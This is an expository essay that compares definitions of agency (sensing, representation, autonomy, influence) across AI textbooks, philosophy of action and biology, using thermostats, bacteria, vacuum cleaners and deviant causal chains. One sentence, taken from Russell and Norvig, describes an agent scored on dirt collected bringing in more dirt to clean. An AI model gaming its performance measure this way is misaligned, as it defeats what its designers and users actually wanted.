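# Defining agency by sensing, internal representation, autonomy and influence on an environment

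## The definition and its parts

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply these words to very different ranges of things. In the widest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, any two things in a causal relation act on each other, so agents are virtually everywhere. Philosophers have usually preferred a narrower sense, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions. Most of the dispute is about cases between these two senses, such as animals, bacteria, machines and organised groups.

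One common definition in that middle ground describes an agent as a system that turns sensory signals into internal representations, uses these to act independently, and can influence its environment. This definition has no single author. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions from early research on software agents, and many of them combine the same few elements. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook of artificial intelligence, counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Pattie Maes of MIT added that the system must act autonomously and towards goals. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford included reasoning as a step between perception and action. In philosophy, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent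 as having states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

Several of these related definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, differ from the four-part definition in requiring no internal representation. Most of the related definitions also mention goals. The four-part definition leaves goals out, so a system that responded to its representations in a regular but pointless way would satisfy the definition's wording.

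### What each part excludes

Sensing is a change inside a system that depends on the state of its environment and can guide what the system does. A falling rock warmed by sunlight does not sense the light, because the warmth does not guide its fall. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a grain of sand in a current with the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor to a nervous system yet swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. The grain and the larva may follow similar paths through the water, so an observer cannot tell from the path alone which is an agent.

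An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, that the system uses as a stand-in for that thing, and that can be wrong. In *Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientist Wooldridge gives the example of a control program whose database contains the entry "valve 221 is open" when the valve is shut. This requirement is meant to exclude simple reflexes, in which a stimulus triggers a response without any intermediate state that could be wrong about the world. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a body and a controller, which receives signals from the body and sends back commands. It similarly treats human reflexes as actions that bypass the controller.

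Autonomy is the degree to which behaviour comes from the system itself rather than from outside control. A remotely piloted drone with its own cameras is a clearer example of missing autonomy than the usual puppet, which also lacks sensing. The drone has sensors and affects the world, but the pilot makes the decisions. Wooldridge uses "autonomy" to mean that an agent can act without the intervention of humans or other systems, and contrasts agents with the "objects" of object-oriented programming. An object controls its internal data, but any other object can invoke its public procedures at will, whereas an agent can decline a request.

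Influence is the difference that a system's actions make, or could make, to its environment. A spectator who could see everything but change nothing would have no influence. The nearest real case in Wooldridge is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections. It got its facts from a user at a keyboard and gave its conclusions back to the user, so it had no direct contact with any patient. Chai and Railton similarly note that people do not typically count programs that recognise digits or predict protein structures as agents. Definitions differ on how much influence, and what kind, an agent needs. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a measurable and persistent change to the environment, which on its reading rules out a basic chatbot. Franklin and Graesser require instead that the system's actions affect what it senses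 later.

Influence and sensing also depend on the surroundings. Franklin and Graesser point out that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent when someone puts it in a dark room. Strictly speaking, a system is an agent with respect to some environment, so the spectator who can't influence one environment may still be an agent in another.

### The loop of sensing and acting

The four parts fit together in a cycle, which Wooldridge writes with a handful of functions:

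1. The environment is in a state *s*.
2. The agent receives a signal that depends on that state: *p* = see(*s*).
3. The agent combines the signal with its existing inner state *i* to form a new one: *i′* = next(*i*, *p*).
4. The agent selects an action on the basis of the new inner state: *a* = action(*i′*).
5. The environment passes into a new state *s′*, which is one of the set of possible results env(*s*, *a*), and the cycle starts again.

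The functions "next" and "action" together make up the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has sensed to what it does. The function "env" returns a set of states because an agent has at best partial control: the same action can fail or have different results in circumstances that look the same. Only "see" connects the inner state with the outside. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) describes this step as an inference from observations to a representation, and stresses that the representation reflects the world only through what has come through the sensors.

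Sensing and influence are easy to find in the symbols, but representation and autonomy are harder. If "see" gives the same signal for every state, the system senses nothing. If "env" gives the same set of results for every action, the system has no influence on its environment. The notation doesn't require the inner state *i* to represent anything, so it could be any data. Nor does the notation guarantee autonomy, because a puppet satisfies every line of the list if one treats the puppeteer as part of its environment and each tug on the strings as a signal *p*.

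Wooldridge observes that for every agent with an inner state there is another that behaves identically without one, because its policy takes the whole history of the environment as input. Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove that an agent has an inner state. *Agents and Environments* replies that in practice no agent has access to its entire history, only to its current signals and what it has remembered, so any agent that must use the past has to store some of it.

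### A thermostat in the loop

An old mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand and contract at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools below the temperature set on the dial, the strip closes an electrical contact and the heater comes on. When the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the contact, turning the heater off.

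Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The state *s* is a cold room, and the signal *p* is "too cold". The device retains nothing from earlier rounds, so its new inner state is just that signal, in the form of a closed contact. The action is "heating on". The room usually warms, but Wooldridge remarks that the heater may have no effect if somebody has left the door open. Once the room reaches 20 degrees, the signal becomes "temperature OK" and the action becomes "heating off".

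Wooldridge also uses the thermostat to show how coarse sensing can be. In the example, the world varies only in whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. This gives four possible states, but the thermostat has only two signals, one for both cold states and one for both warm states, so a change of Prime Minister cannot affect the heating.

The thermostat fits the definition surprisingly well. It senses, because the position of its strip depends on the room's temperature and controls the heater. It influences its environment, because the heater changes the room and therefore what the thermostat senses next. It is also autonomous in Wooldridge's sense, because nobody intervenes between the reading and the switching, although a person set the dial. It arguably even has an internal representation. The strip varies with the temperature, the circuit uses it as a measure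 of the temperature, and it can be wrong, because a lamp just below the thermostat will keep the heater off in a freezing room. Whether this is enough depends on what representation requires. Shea's *Representation and Agency* distinguishes approaches on which a certain pattern of behaviour suffices from approaches that require real internal representations of certain kinds, and the thermostat has a better chance on the former.

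Franklin and Graesser accept the result and state that a thermostat meets every requirement of their own definition, as does a bacterium. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook as *Agents and Environments*, also calls a thermostat an agent, with preferences built in that it arguably does not know it has. Others refuse. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, write that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. They offer this as an intuition and cite no survey, but Wooldridge, who does call it an agent, concedes that we are not used to thinking of it as one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies it the title on the ground that it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and has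 no means of appraising what the difference signifies. (On the view that agency is relative to an observer, the verdict can vary with the frame.)

### How to test a definition

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot exist without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* entry gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life, though they are not sufficient. Being born within the sound of the Bow Bells is, by tradition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Likewise, for the four conditions to fully define agency, every agent must meet all four, and anything that meets all four must be an agent.

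The conditions are not sufficient if a thermostat meets all of them and is not an agent, and representation is not necessary if a bacterium is an agent but represents nothing. Both counterexamples depend on a prior judgement about what counts as an agent. Anyone who does not share that judgement can keep the definition and accept that the thermostat is an agent or that the bacterium is not.

Franklin and Graesser test the definition of an agent against a payroll program. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent. Franklin and Graesser therefore add that an agent must act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so as to affect what it senses in the future. This excludes the payroll program, which runs once and stops, and whose output would not normally change its later input. A thermostat still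 qualifies, and they accept this rather than tighten the definition further.

Kagan and colleagues propose only one necessary condition for agency, based on how a system processes information. Class I systems map input directly to output and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states but fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity, and they propose that only these systems can be agents. Because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, a system can meet it and still not be an agent. Their examples make the line between Classes I and II unclear, since they list classical on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, though "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. Both kinds of thermostat are still ruled out as agents, because neither class qualifies.

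Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as yes-or-no. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each system is a point in a space with these seven dimensions, so two systems may differ without either being more of an agent overall. A motion-sensitive light switch, which has a fixed response to a stimulus, is near the bottom, and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room is somewhat higher. On this view, it is much less of a problem if a definition counts a thermostat as an agent, because the thermostat can be an agent to a very small degree. The view still needs a lower limit, since Chai and Railton hold that a drifting grain of sand is fundamentally different from a larva, and that all agents are systems but not all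 systems are agents.

Russell and Norvig meant the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable for an engineer but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a bacterium really acts.

### Responsibility, free will and the feeling of acting

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with agency.

Moral agency is the capacity to bear responsibility for what one does. List treats it as more demanding than intentional agency, because an animal or a robot may pursue goals based on something like beliefs and still not be an appropriate target for blame. We also hold people responsible for some effects that none of their intentional acts or omissions explains. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, gives omissions, negligence and strict liability as examples. Deciding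 whether something is an agent therefore does not settle whether it is responsible, or vice versa.

The definition leaves open whether an agent has free will, meaning that it could have chosen otherwise or is in some deeper sense the source of its choices. Even a much stricter account can leave this open. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require that an agent build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. They argue that a system could do all this whether or not the laws of nature fix its every step, provided that its modelling and selection are not entirely random. Autonomy in the four-part definition likewise requires independence from an outside controller, but not from the laws of physics.

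The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who causes an action or its effect. Nothing in the loop of sensing and acting requires such an experience, though some authors include a first-person perspective or a feeling of ownership in their definition of agency, as Kagan and colleagues note. Experiments on illusions of control have also shown that the sense of agency can be mistaken.

### Three views of agency

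The four-part definition belongs to a family of views on which anything that senses, represents and acts is an agent, whatever it is made of. A second view ties agency to self-maintaining organisation. In a 2009 account summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents because they regulate their exchanges with the environment to keep themselves in existence. Artificial systems do not yet qualify on that account. A third view makes agency relative to a reference frame, meaning prior choices such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of the perspective, not of the system. The three views differ on whether an agent must represent anything, how independent and influential it must be, and whether it must be aware of itself. It is also unclear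 whether any agent could fully understand its own influence, since it would have to predict its own actions and know all their consequences.

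## Agents as systems that sense, represent and act

The four-part definition rests on the view that anything that senses, represents and acts is an agent, whether it is made of cells, circuits or people. The best argument for this view is that such systems need a particular kind of explanation. Sponge larvae start in different places and meet different currents, yet they can find somewhere to anchor. A list of the forces on each larva would account for its path but would not show what the paths have in common. Chai and Railton argue that the behaviour of a larva, like that of a robot vacuum cleaner, is best explained as the use of outside information and internal resources to accomplish a task. The same explanation works for both because it depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. The view also makes the origin of agency less puzzling. Even very simple agents can secure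 what they need to survive and reproduce, so agency could arise from parts that were not agents and then develop gradually.

Representation matters because sensors rarely reveal everything that bears on a decision. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, give the example of a driver who wants to change lanes. While the driver is not looking in the mirror, the view ahead is the same whether or not there is a car in the next lane, but the right action is different. The driver therefore has to keep track of the car, which takes two kinds of knowledge. One is how the world changes by itself: an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago. The other is how the driver's own actions change it: moving to the right leaves a gap in the old lane. Together these make up a world model. (Later proofs that capable agents have world models give this argument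 a mathematical form.)

### Three definitions from the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, "agent" was a fashionable word in computer science but had no agreed meaning. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "What is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "What is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers.

Russell and Norvig's definition is the broadest of the period. It counts as an agent anything that one can view as sensing and acting on its environment. Any agent can be described completely by a table that gives its action for every sequence of signals it could have received. Most of these tables are too long to write out, since one for chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, but a short program can often do the same job. One of their examples of an agent is a calculator's square-root function, which receives keystrokes as signals and acts by displaying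 a number. A clock is a "degenerate" agent because it receives no signals. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but it is still doing the right thing given that it cannot sense anything.

On this approach, an agent need not represent its goals. Russell and Norvig judge success by a performance measure that outside observers choose, and the square-root function scores perfectly without containing a description of that measure. They require more of an *intelligent* agent, including autonomy, by which they mean that its own experience determines its behaviour. This is more demanding than freedom from human control. A manufacturer who somehow knew about the trip to Australia could build a clock that moved its hands at the right moment, but the intelligence would belong to the manufacturer. Some animal behaviour falls short in the same way. A dung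 beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and still makes the movements of plugging the entrance.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

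- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

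Social ability and pro-activeness are the additions to Russell and Norvig's definition. They seem to exclude a thermostat, which has no language and never takes the initiative. Requiring social ability makes sense for software that has to cooperate with other software, but it is a strange condition for agency in general, because a solitary animal can act without communicating.

The stronger notion adds that researchers design or describe the system in terms normally used for people, such as belief, knowledge and intention. This involves representation, because to believe something is to represent the world as being a certain way. However, one can describe even a very simple system in these terms. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want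 it to. Shoham objected that this description gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation of the switch.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would cover people, animals, robots and some software but exclude ordinary programs. They require an agent to persist over time, pursue its own agenda and act in ways that affect what it senses later. These conditions are stricter than anything in Russell and Norvig's basic definition. The agenda may come from evolution or from a designer. They don't list autonomy separately because they think a system pursuing its own agenda is already autonomous. In their example, even an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him acts autonomously, because consulting George and obeying him both serve that drive, although they concede that this agent is on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. Their definition doesn't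 require representation either, since they explicitly allow agents that act without consulting any internal model.

### Payroll programs and spell checkers

Franklin and Graesser used the payroll program to test rival definitions as well as their own. An IBM white paper defined intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user "with some degree of independence or autonomy", using some knowledge of the user's goals. Franklin and Graesser asked whether this would include a payroll program that called itself on a certain day each month. They also asked whether Wooldridge and Jennings's definition would include one with a graphical interface and a primitive language for communicating. Franklin and Graesser's own definition excludes an ordinary payroll program because it lacks both feedback and persistence.

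The same test separates two kinds of spell checker. One that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they appear might well be. Both correct spelling, so the distinction depends on whether the program keeps sensing and acting in a loop rather than on its task.

However, the test is less decisive than it looks. Suppose that a payroll program adds each month's pay to a running total and reads that total the next month to work out the tax, so its output affects its later input. Suppose it also starts itself on the last working day of the month. It is idle most of the time, but a robot vacuum cleaner that wakes up now and then to check for dust is often idle too. The only remaining condition is that the program pursue its own agenda, and Franklin and Graesser let designers supply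 the agenda. The program therefore comes very close to being an agent. This would probably not trouble them, since they expected their definition to fail "around the edges" and held that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

Philosophers came to a similar view by starting from human action. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose first essay dates from 1963, explains acting for a reason in terms of two mental states. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. If I flip a switch to turn on the light, I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. The belief represents how things are, and the desire represents how I want them to be.

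In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch to turn on a light, which also alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one event with several descriptions. The person turns on the light intentionally and alerts the prowler unintentionally, but does both. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. A system is then an agent if it can act intentionally.

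When Davidson wrote the 1963 essay, many philosophers denied that reasons were causes. They thought a reason explains an action by showing its point, for example that a driver raised an arm to signal. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise an arm, but may be waving to a friend. Both explanations make sense of the movement, and they differ in which desire and belief produced it. This argument underlies the standard theory of action, which holds that behaviour is an intentional action when mental states that make sense of it also cause it in the right way.

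The words "in the right way" are needed because of what philosophers call deviant causal chains. Davidson discusses a case of Daniel Bennett's in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man's desire and belief caused the death he wanted, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that events must at least roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. This handles the case fairly well, because the stampede was not part of the man's plan.

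It does not help with Davidson's own example. A climber holds another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, and nothing odd happens outside his body, but he does not let go intentionally. As Brewer puts it, the belief and desire give the climber a reason for letting go, but they are not why he does it. This case is more damaging than the one with the pigs because the gunman did fire a gun, whereas the climber performs no action at all.

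Davidson considered requiring that the climber also *want* to loosen his hold, but saw that this would not work because that want could unnerve him too. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. He still believed that actions have mental causes, but gave up on using this to define action.

Most later defenders of the theory have been more hopeful. Their main reply, which Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop among others developed, is that the mental states must guide the movement as well as start it. When a climber lets go on purpose, the way his fingers open depends on the details of his intention. Had he meant to let the rope out slowly, or with only his left hand, his fingers would have moved differently. A fit of nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way whatever he had in mind. A definition of agency must not presuppose agency, and this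 reply handles the climber case without doing so. It also fits the loop of sensing and acting, because guiding a movement usually means correcting it along the way.

The reply is weaker when the guidance passes through another person. If a scientist reads a patient's intentions from the brain and stimulates the patient's muscles to match them exactly, the movements are fully sensitive to the intentions, but it is unclear whether they are the patient's actions, the scientist's or both. A definition of agency could exclude causal chains that run through a second agent, but it would then be circular. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues instead that no general criterion of deviance is needed.

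Some critics think that deviant chains are a symptom of a deeper fault. They argue that if an action is just an event caused by other events, the agent disappears, and things merely happen in and around a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies that no desire or intention has to play the part of the agent, because the agent is the human being who acts. I find this convincing as far as it goes, since a digestive system digests even though no single chemical reaction in it does.

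### When a movement is the agent's own

Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which limits the standard theory to human beings. Fred Dretske, who also defended the theory, developed a version in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that extends to other animals. In this version, behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state causes a bodily movement, not the movement alone. Explaining behaviour therefore means explaining why that state causes that movement.

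An inner state can represent something and still have effects that do not depend on what it represents. Dretske compares this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break whatever they meant. On Dretske's view, a movement is an agent's own only when what the inner state represents helps explain why that state causes the movement. Dretske later applied this idea to machines, plants and animals.

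In a thermostat, the bend of the metal strip carries information about the temperature and switches on the heater. An engineer connected the strip to the heater because they knew it carried that information. The explanation for the connection depends on the engineer's beliefs and purposes, so the thermostat's behaviour is not its own in the relevant sense.

No engineer designed the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that can change from red to white flowers during the summer, which helps it attract the pollinators still around. Some inner state tracks the season and causes the change. Natural selection explains why plants with this arrangement are common, since their ancestors reproduced more successfully. But Dretske argues that it does not explain why the state has this effect in an individual plant, which inherited the connection rather than learning it.

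In an animal that learns, the content of a representation can shape behaviour without help from a designer. A bird that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly, for example, will then avoid butterflies with that wing pattern. The inner state that registers the pattern now causes avoidance because, in the bird's past, it indicated food that made the bird sick. The bird can also be wrong, as when it avoids an edible butterfly that looks like a monarch.

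Dretske's distinction is between learned and unlearned behaviour, so it cuts across the three groups. A sponge larva's inborn attraction to light is unlearned, like the flower's change of colour. A machine that learns from its own experience seems to belong with the bird, and it would also be autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense. Dretske's account is weak in the low status it gives to evolution. Selection, like learning, favours a connection because of what an inner state indicates, but does so over many generations. If selection does not count, a newly hatched turtle crawling to the sea is not yet doing anything of its own, which is hard to accept.

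### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton avoid having to choose one decisive feature. They make learning one of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. **Representation:** detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. **Goal-directedness:** having or acquiring goals or values, and spending internal resources such as energy on them.
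3. **Expectation:** combining representation and goals to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. **Decision-making:** selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring:** forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. **Learning:** detecting when a situation or result differs from what was expected, and revising expectations to match.
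7. **Autonomy:** exercising the other six more or less without outside control or intervention.

The capacities depend on one another. A system cannot assign values to its options without representing them and having a goal, and it cannot learn from a surprise unless it expected something. Together, the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances, which is why Chai and Railton treat them as a connected kind rather than a list of separate features. Acting also helps a system learn, because every action based on an expectation tests that expectation.

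The sponge larva ranks low on this scheme because it cannot plan. The robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering at random, starts up periodically to check for dust, and turns itself on or off as the dust level changes. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

A system can score high on some capacities and low on others. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and made moves that nobody had taught it, but it did not choose to play chess. Chai and Railton note that people still set the final goals of most AI agents, which can choose only sub-goals and plans. Animals, including humans, can also revise their final goals.

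### A stricter definition for software

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent much more strictly, as a computational entity with four components (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* is a goal specification, which may be partial and may change. Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running. *M* is a memory that persists between interactions, and *E* is an interface to the environment, consisting of the available actions and observations.

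The unusual component is Π. Most programs execute a policy that a developer has written. A Kubernetes operator, for example, manages other software on a group of computers. It compares the system's actual state with the desired state and applies known corrections, much as a thermostat does with temperature. It runs continuously and nobody supervises each step, but Foster denies that it is an agent because its policy is fixed. Foster excludes a robot that follows a pre-programmed path for the same reason.

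A stateless language model fails to qualify as an agent for different reasons. It takes in a prompt and produces a response, but it keeps no memory of the interaction, so it pursues no goal from one interaction to the next. Engineers can make the same model part of an agent by placing it in a lasting loop with a memory, a goal and tools, though the agent is then the whole arrangement and not the model alone.

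Foster anticipates the objection that planning software has long generated its own courses of action. A program called Remote Agent did this for a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. Foster replies that engineers had to give such planners an explicit model of the possible states and the effects of each action, whereas current agents must partly work these out as they go. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended policy generators, and applies the word "agency" only to the last.

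### Undefined words and matters of degree

All these definitions rely on words that are nearly as unclear as "agent". Franklin and Graesser complained that Russell and Norvig left "sensing" and "acting" too loose. The same complaint applies to their own definition, though they partly answered it by describing the environment as a set of possible states with a rule *T* that takes each state to the next. Sensing gives the agent part of the current state, and an action is any difference the agent makes to how *T* works. This is precise but very broad. A stone that is warmed by the sun and then warms the ground would count as sensing and acting, because it receives something from its environment and changes it. To exclude the stone, one has to add that what the system senses guides what it does, and "guides" also needs explaining.

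"Goal" is even harder to define. Franklin and Graesser treat an agent's drives as basic and built in. Foster deliberately leaves open what it takes to satisfy a goal. Russell and Norvig's performance measure belongs to the observer, and they warn that it can fail to match what anyone wanted. For example, an agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up may bring in more dirt to clean. The philosophical accounts are more helpful here. The reply to the climber case makes "guides" testable, because we can ask whether the movement would have changed if the inner state had been different. Dretske adds a way to tell whether a state's content matters to what it does. Both ideas replace an appeal to intuition with a question about causes, though some borderline cases remain.

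A simpler answer to the complaint that the definitions include too much is that agency comes in different profiles and degrees. Chai and Railton can grant even a single nerve cell the most minimal dimension of agency, because calling something an agent no longer implies much. It is then more useful to ask which capacities a system has and how developed each one is.

This answer addresses the objection that the account includes too much, but not the objection that it is vague. Placing a system on a scale of goal-directedness requires already knowing what it is to have a goal, and Chai and Railton give no units for any of their seven scales. Even if agency comes in degrees, people can disagree about where the word "agent" should start to apply. Foster would presumably exclude a vacuum cleaner whose makers had fixed its cleaning routine in advance, whereas Chai and Railton count theirs as an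 agent. They could agree about everything such a machine can do, so this part of the dispute is largely about which use of the word is more helpful.

Whether a goal belongs to the system itself seems a more substantial question. A vacuum cleaner gains nothing from a clean floor and will not fall apart if the floor stays dirty. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to arise from its own activity, so for them a vacuum cleaner differs in kind from an agent, however high it scores on the seven capacities.

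## Agents as self-maintaining systems

A bacterium dies if it fails to find food, but a vacuum cleaner is not damaged if it leaves a floor dirty. The view that ties agency to self-maintaining organisation starts from this difference. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) formulated the view in *Defining Agency*, and many later authors have built on or criticised their version.

They shared the complaint that earlier definitions rest on unclear words, so they began with a description that they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they drew three conditions. Each is necessary, and together they are meant to be sufficient:

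- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its environment.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates that interaction by norms of its own.

### Marking oneself off

An observer can group things into a system almost at will. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to treat them as one thing. Gravity holds a planetary system together, and mechanical links hold a clock together. Even so, what belongs to the clock *as a clock* depends on someone's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for equally weak reasons. A robot's parts form a body that moves as a unit, and the whole does something its designer considers useful.

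A living cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so its boundary exists whether or not anyone observes it. The authors insist that an agent's boundary must not depend on an observer, because the observer would be another agent whose own boundary would need explaining. They take the contrast between organisms and artefacts from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism's identity is its own, while an artefact has only the identity people give it.

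### The gliding bird and the diver

It is harder to say what makes a system the "active source" of an interaction. One proposal is that an agent supplies and directs the energy. On this view, a cell acts when it pumps ions through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water has flowed into it. However, a bird gliding towards a target also seems to act, although it supplies little of the energy. It lets the wind carry it and steers with very small wing movements. One could reply that these movements cause the flight, but "cause" would then have to mean something other than "supply the energy for".

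Another proposal uses statistics to identify the agent as the system whose internal changes reliably precede and predict changes in the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives off a cliff into the sea with one who falls. Gravity and the air dominate both descents except for a split second at the edge. A statistical measure would probably fail to detect the difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls. Such measures also tend to assume that the process's statistical properties stay constant over time and that the interactions are close to linear, which is often false.

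The authors therefore use a weaker notion than causation, which they call modulation. An agent does not have to drive the whole interaction, but it must be able to change the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They express this in three equations:

1. d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
2. d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
3. Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is a subset of *Q*

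*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. The left-hand sides of the first two equations are the rates at which these states change, and *F* and *G* are the rules that determine those rates. Both rules depend on both states, so the first two equations are symmetrical. *Q* is the set of conditions and constraints on the interaction, including constraints inside the agent and the environment. The agent can change only some of these, called *p*, and Δ*p* is the change. *H* is the rule that determines this change from the agent's state, and *T* is the interval during which it applies. The asymmetry is that there is no matching equation in which *E* determines *p*.

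Before the jump, the diver presses down on the rock and the rock presses back, as equations 1 and 2 allow. Contact with the ground is one of the conditions in *p*. During a brief interval *T*, the diver's leg muscles contract (a change in *S*) and the contact ends (Δ*p*). Equations 1 and 2 still hold, but now under free-fall conditions, in which the environment dominates. The same muscle movements in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, because the rest of *Q* would be different. If a gust of wind blows someone off the cliff, *p* changes in much the same way, but equation 3 does not describe the change because it comes from *E*.

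Modulation explains the gliding bird equally well, since the bird changes the wind's effect on it by altering the angle of its wings. But modulation does not fully distinguish diving from falling, since a change in *S* also causes someone who faints at the edge to lose contact with the ground. The authors accept that an action must be aimed at an outcome and that interactional asymmetry does not fully capture this, so they use normativity to account for it.

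A more technical problem is that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. If the modeller treats contact with the ground as part of *E*, equation 2 already covers the change and the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues concede this and call their account of asymmetry incomplete, though they point out that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to rewrite as ordinary variables. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, object that the definition first identifies an individual and then has it adjust a set of predefined conditions. They instead treat modulation as an effect of the whole coupled system, and propose measuring it by how the system's causal boundary shifts over time.

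### Five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does it follow a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
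| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas is not an individual, because its container limits it from outside and it has no identity of its own. Actions and norms must belong to an individual, so the gas can have neither.

In passive osmosis, water or dissolved substances cross the cell's membrane without the cell doing anything to move them. The result may be what the cell needs, such as a better balance of sugar, but the cell did not bring it about. Similarly, the kitten has to stay within a certain range of temperatures to live, but its mother regulates the interaction that keeps it warm. A patient on an operating table also benefits from the surgeon's actions without performing them.

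The tremor has the opposite fault, since it comes from the person's own body but isn't governed by any norm that the person has. This case is the strongest support for the normativity condition, because a definition that required only an individual and an inner source of movement would count the tremor as an action. The table calls the person the active source because the person is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements. This is close to the energy criterion that the paper rejects because of the gliding bird, although the paper accepts that energy is a good guide in clear cases.

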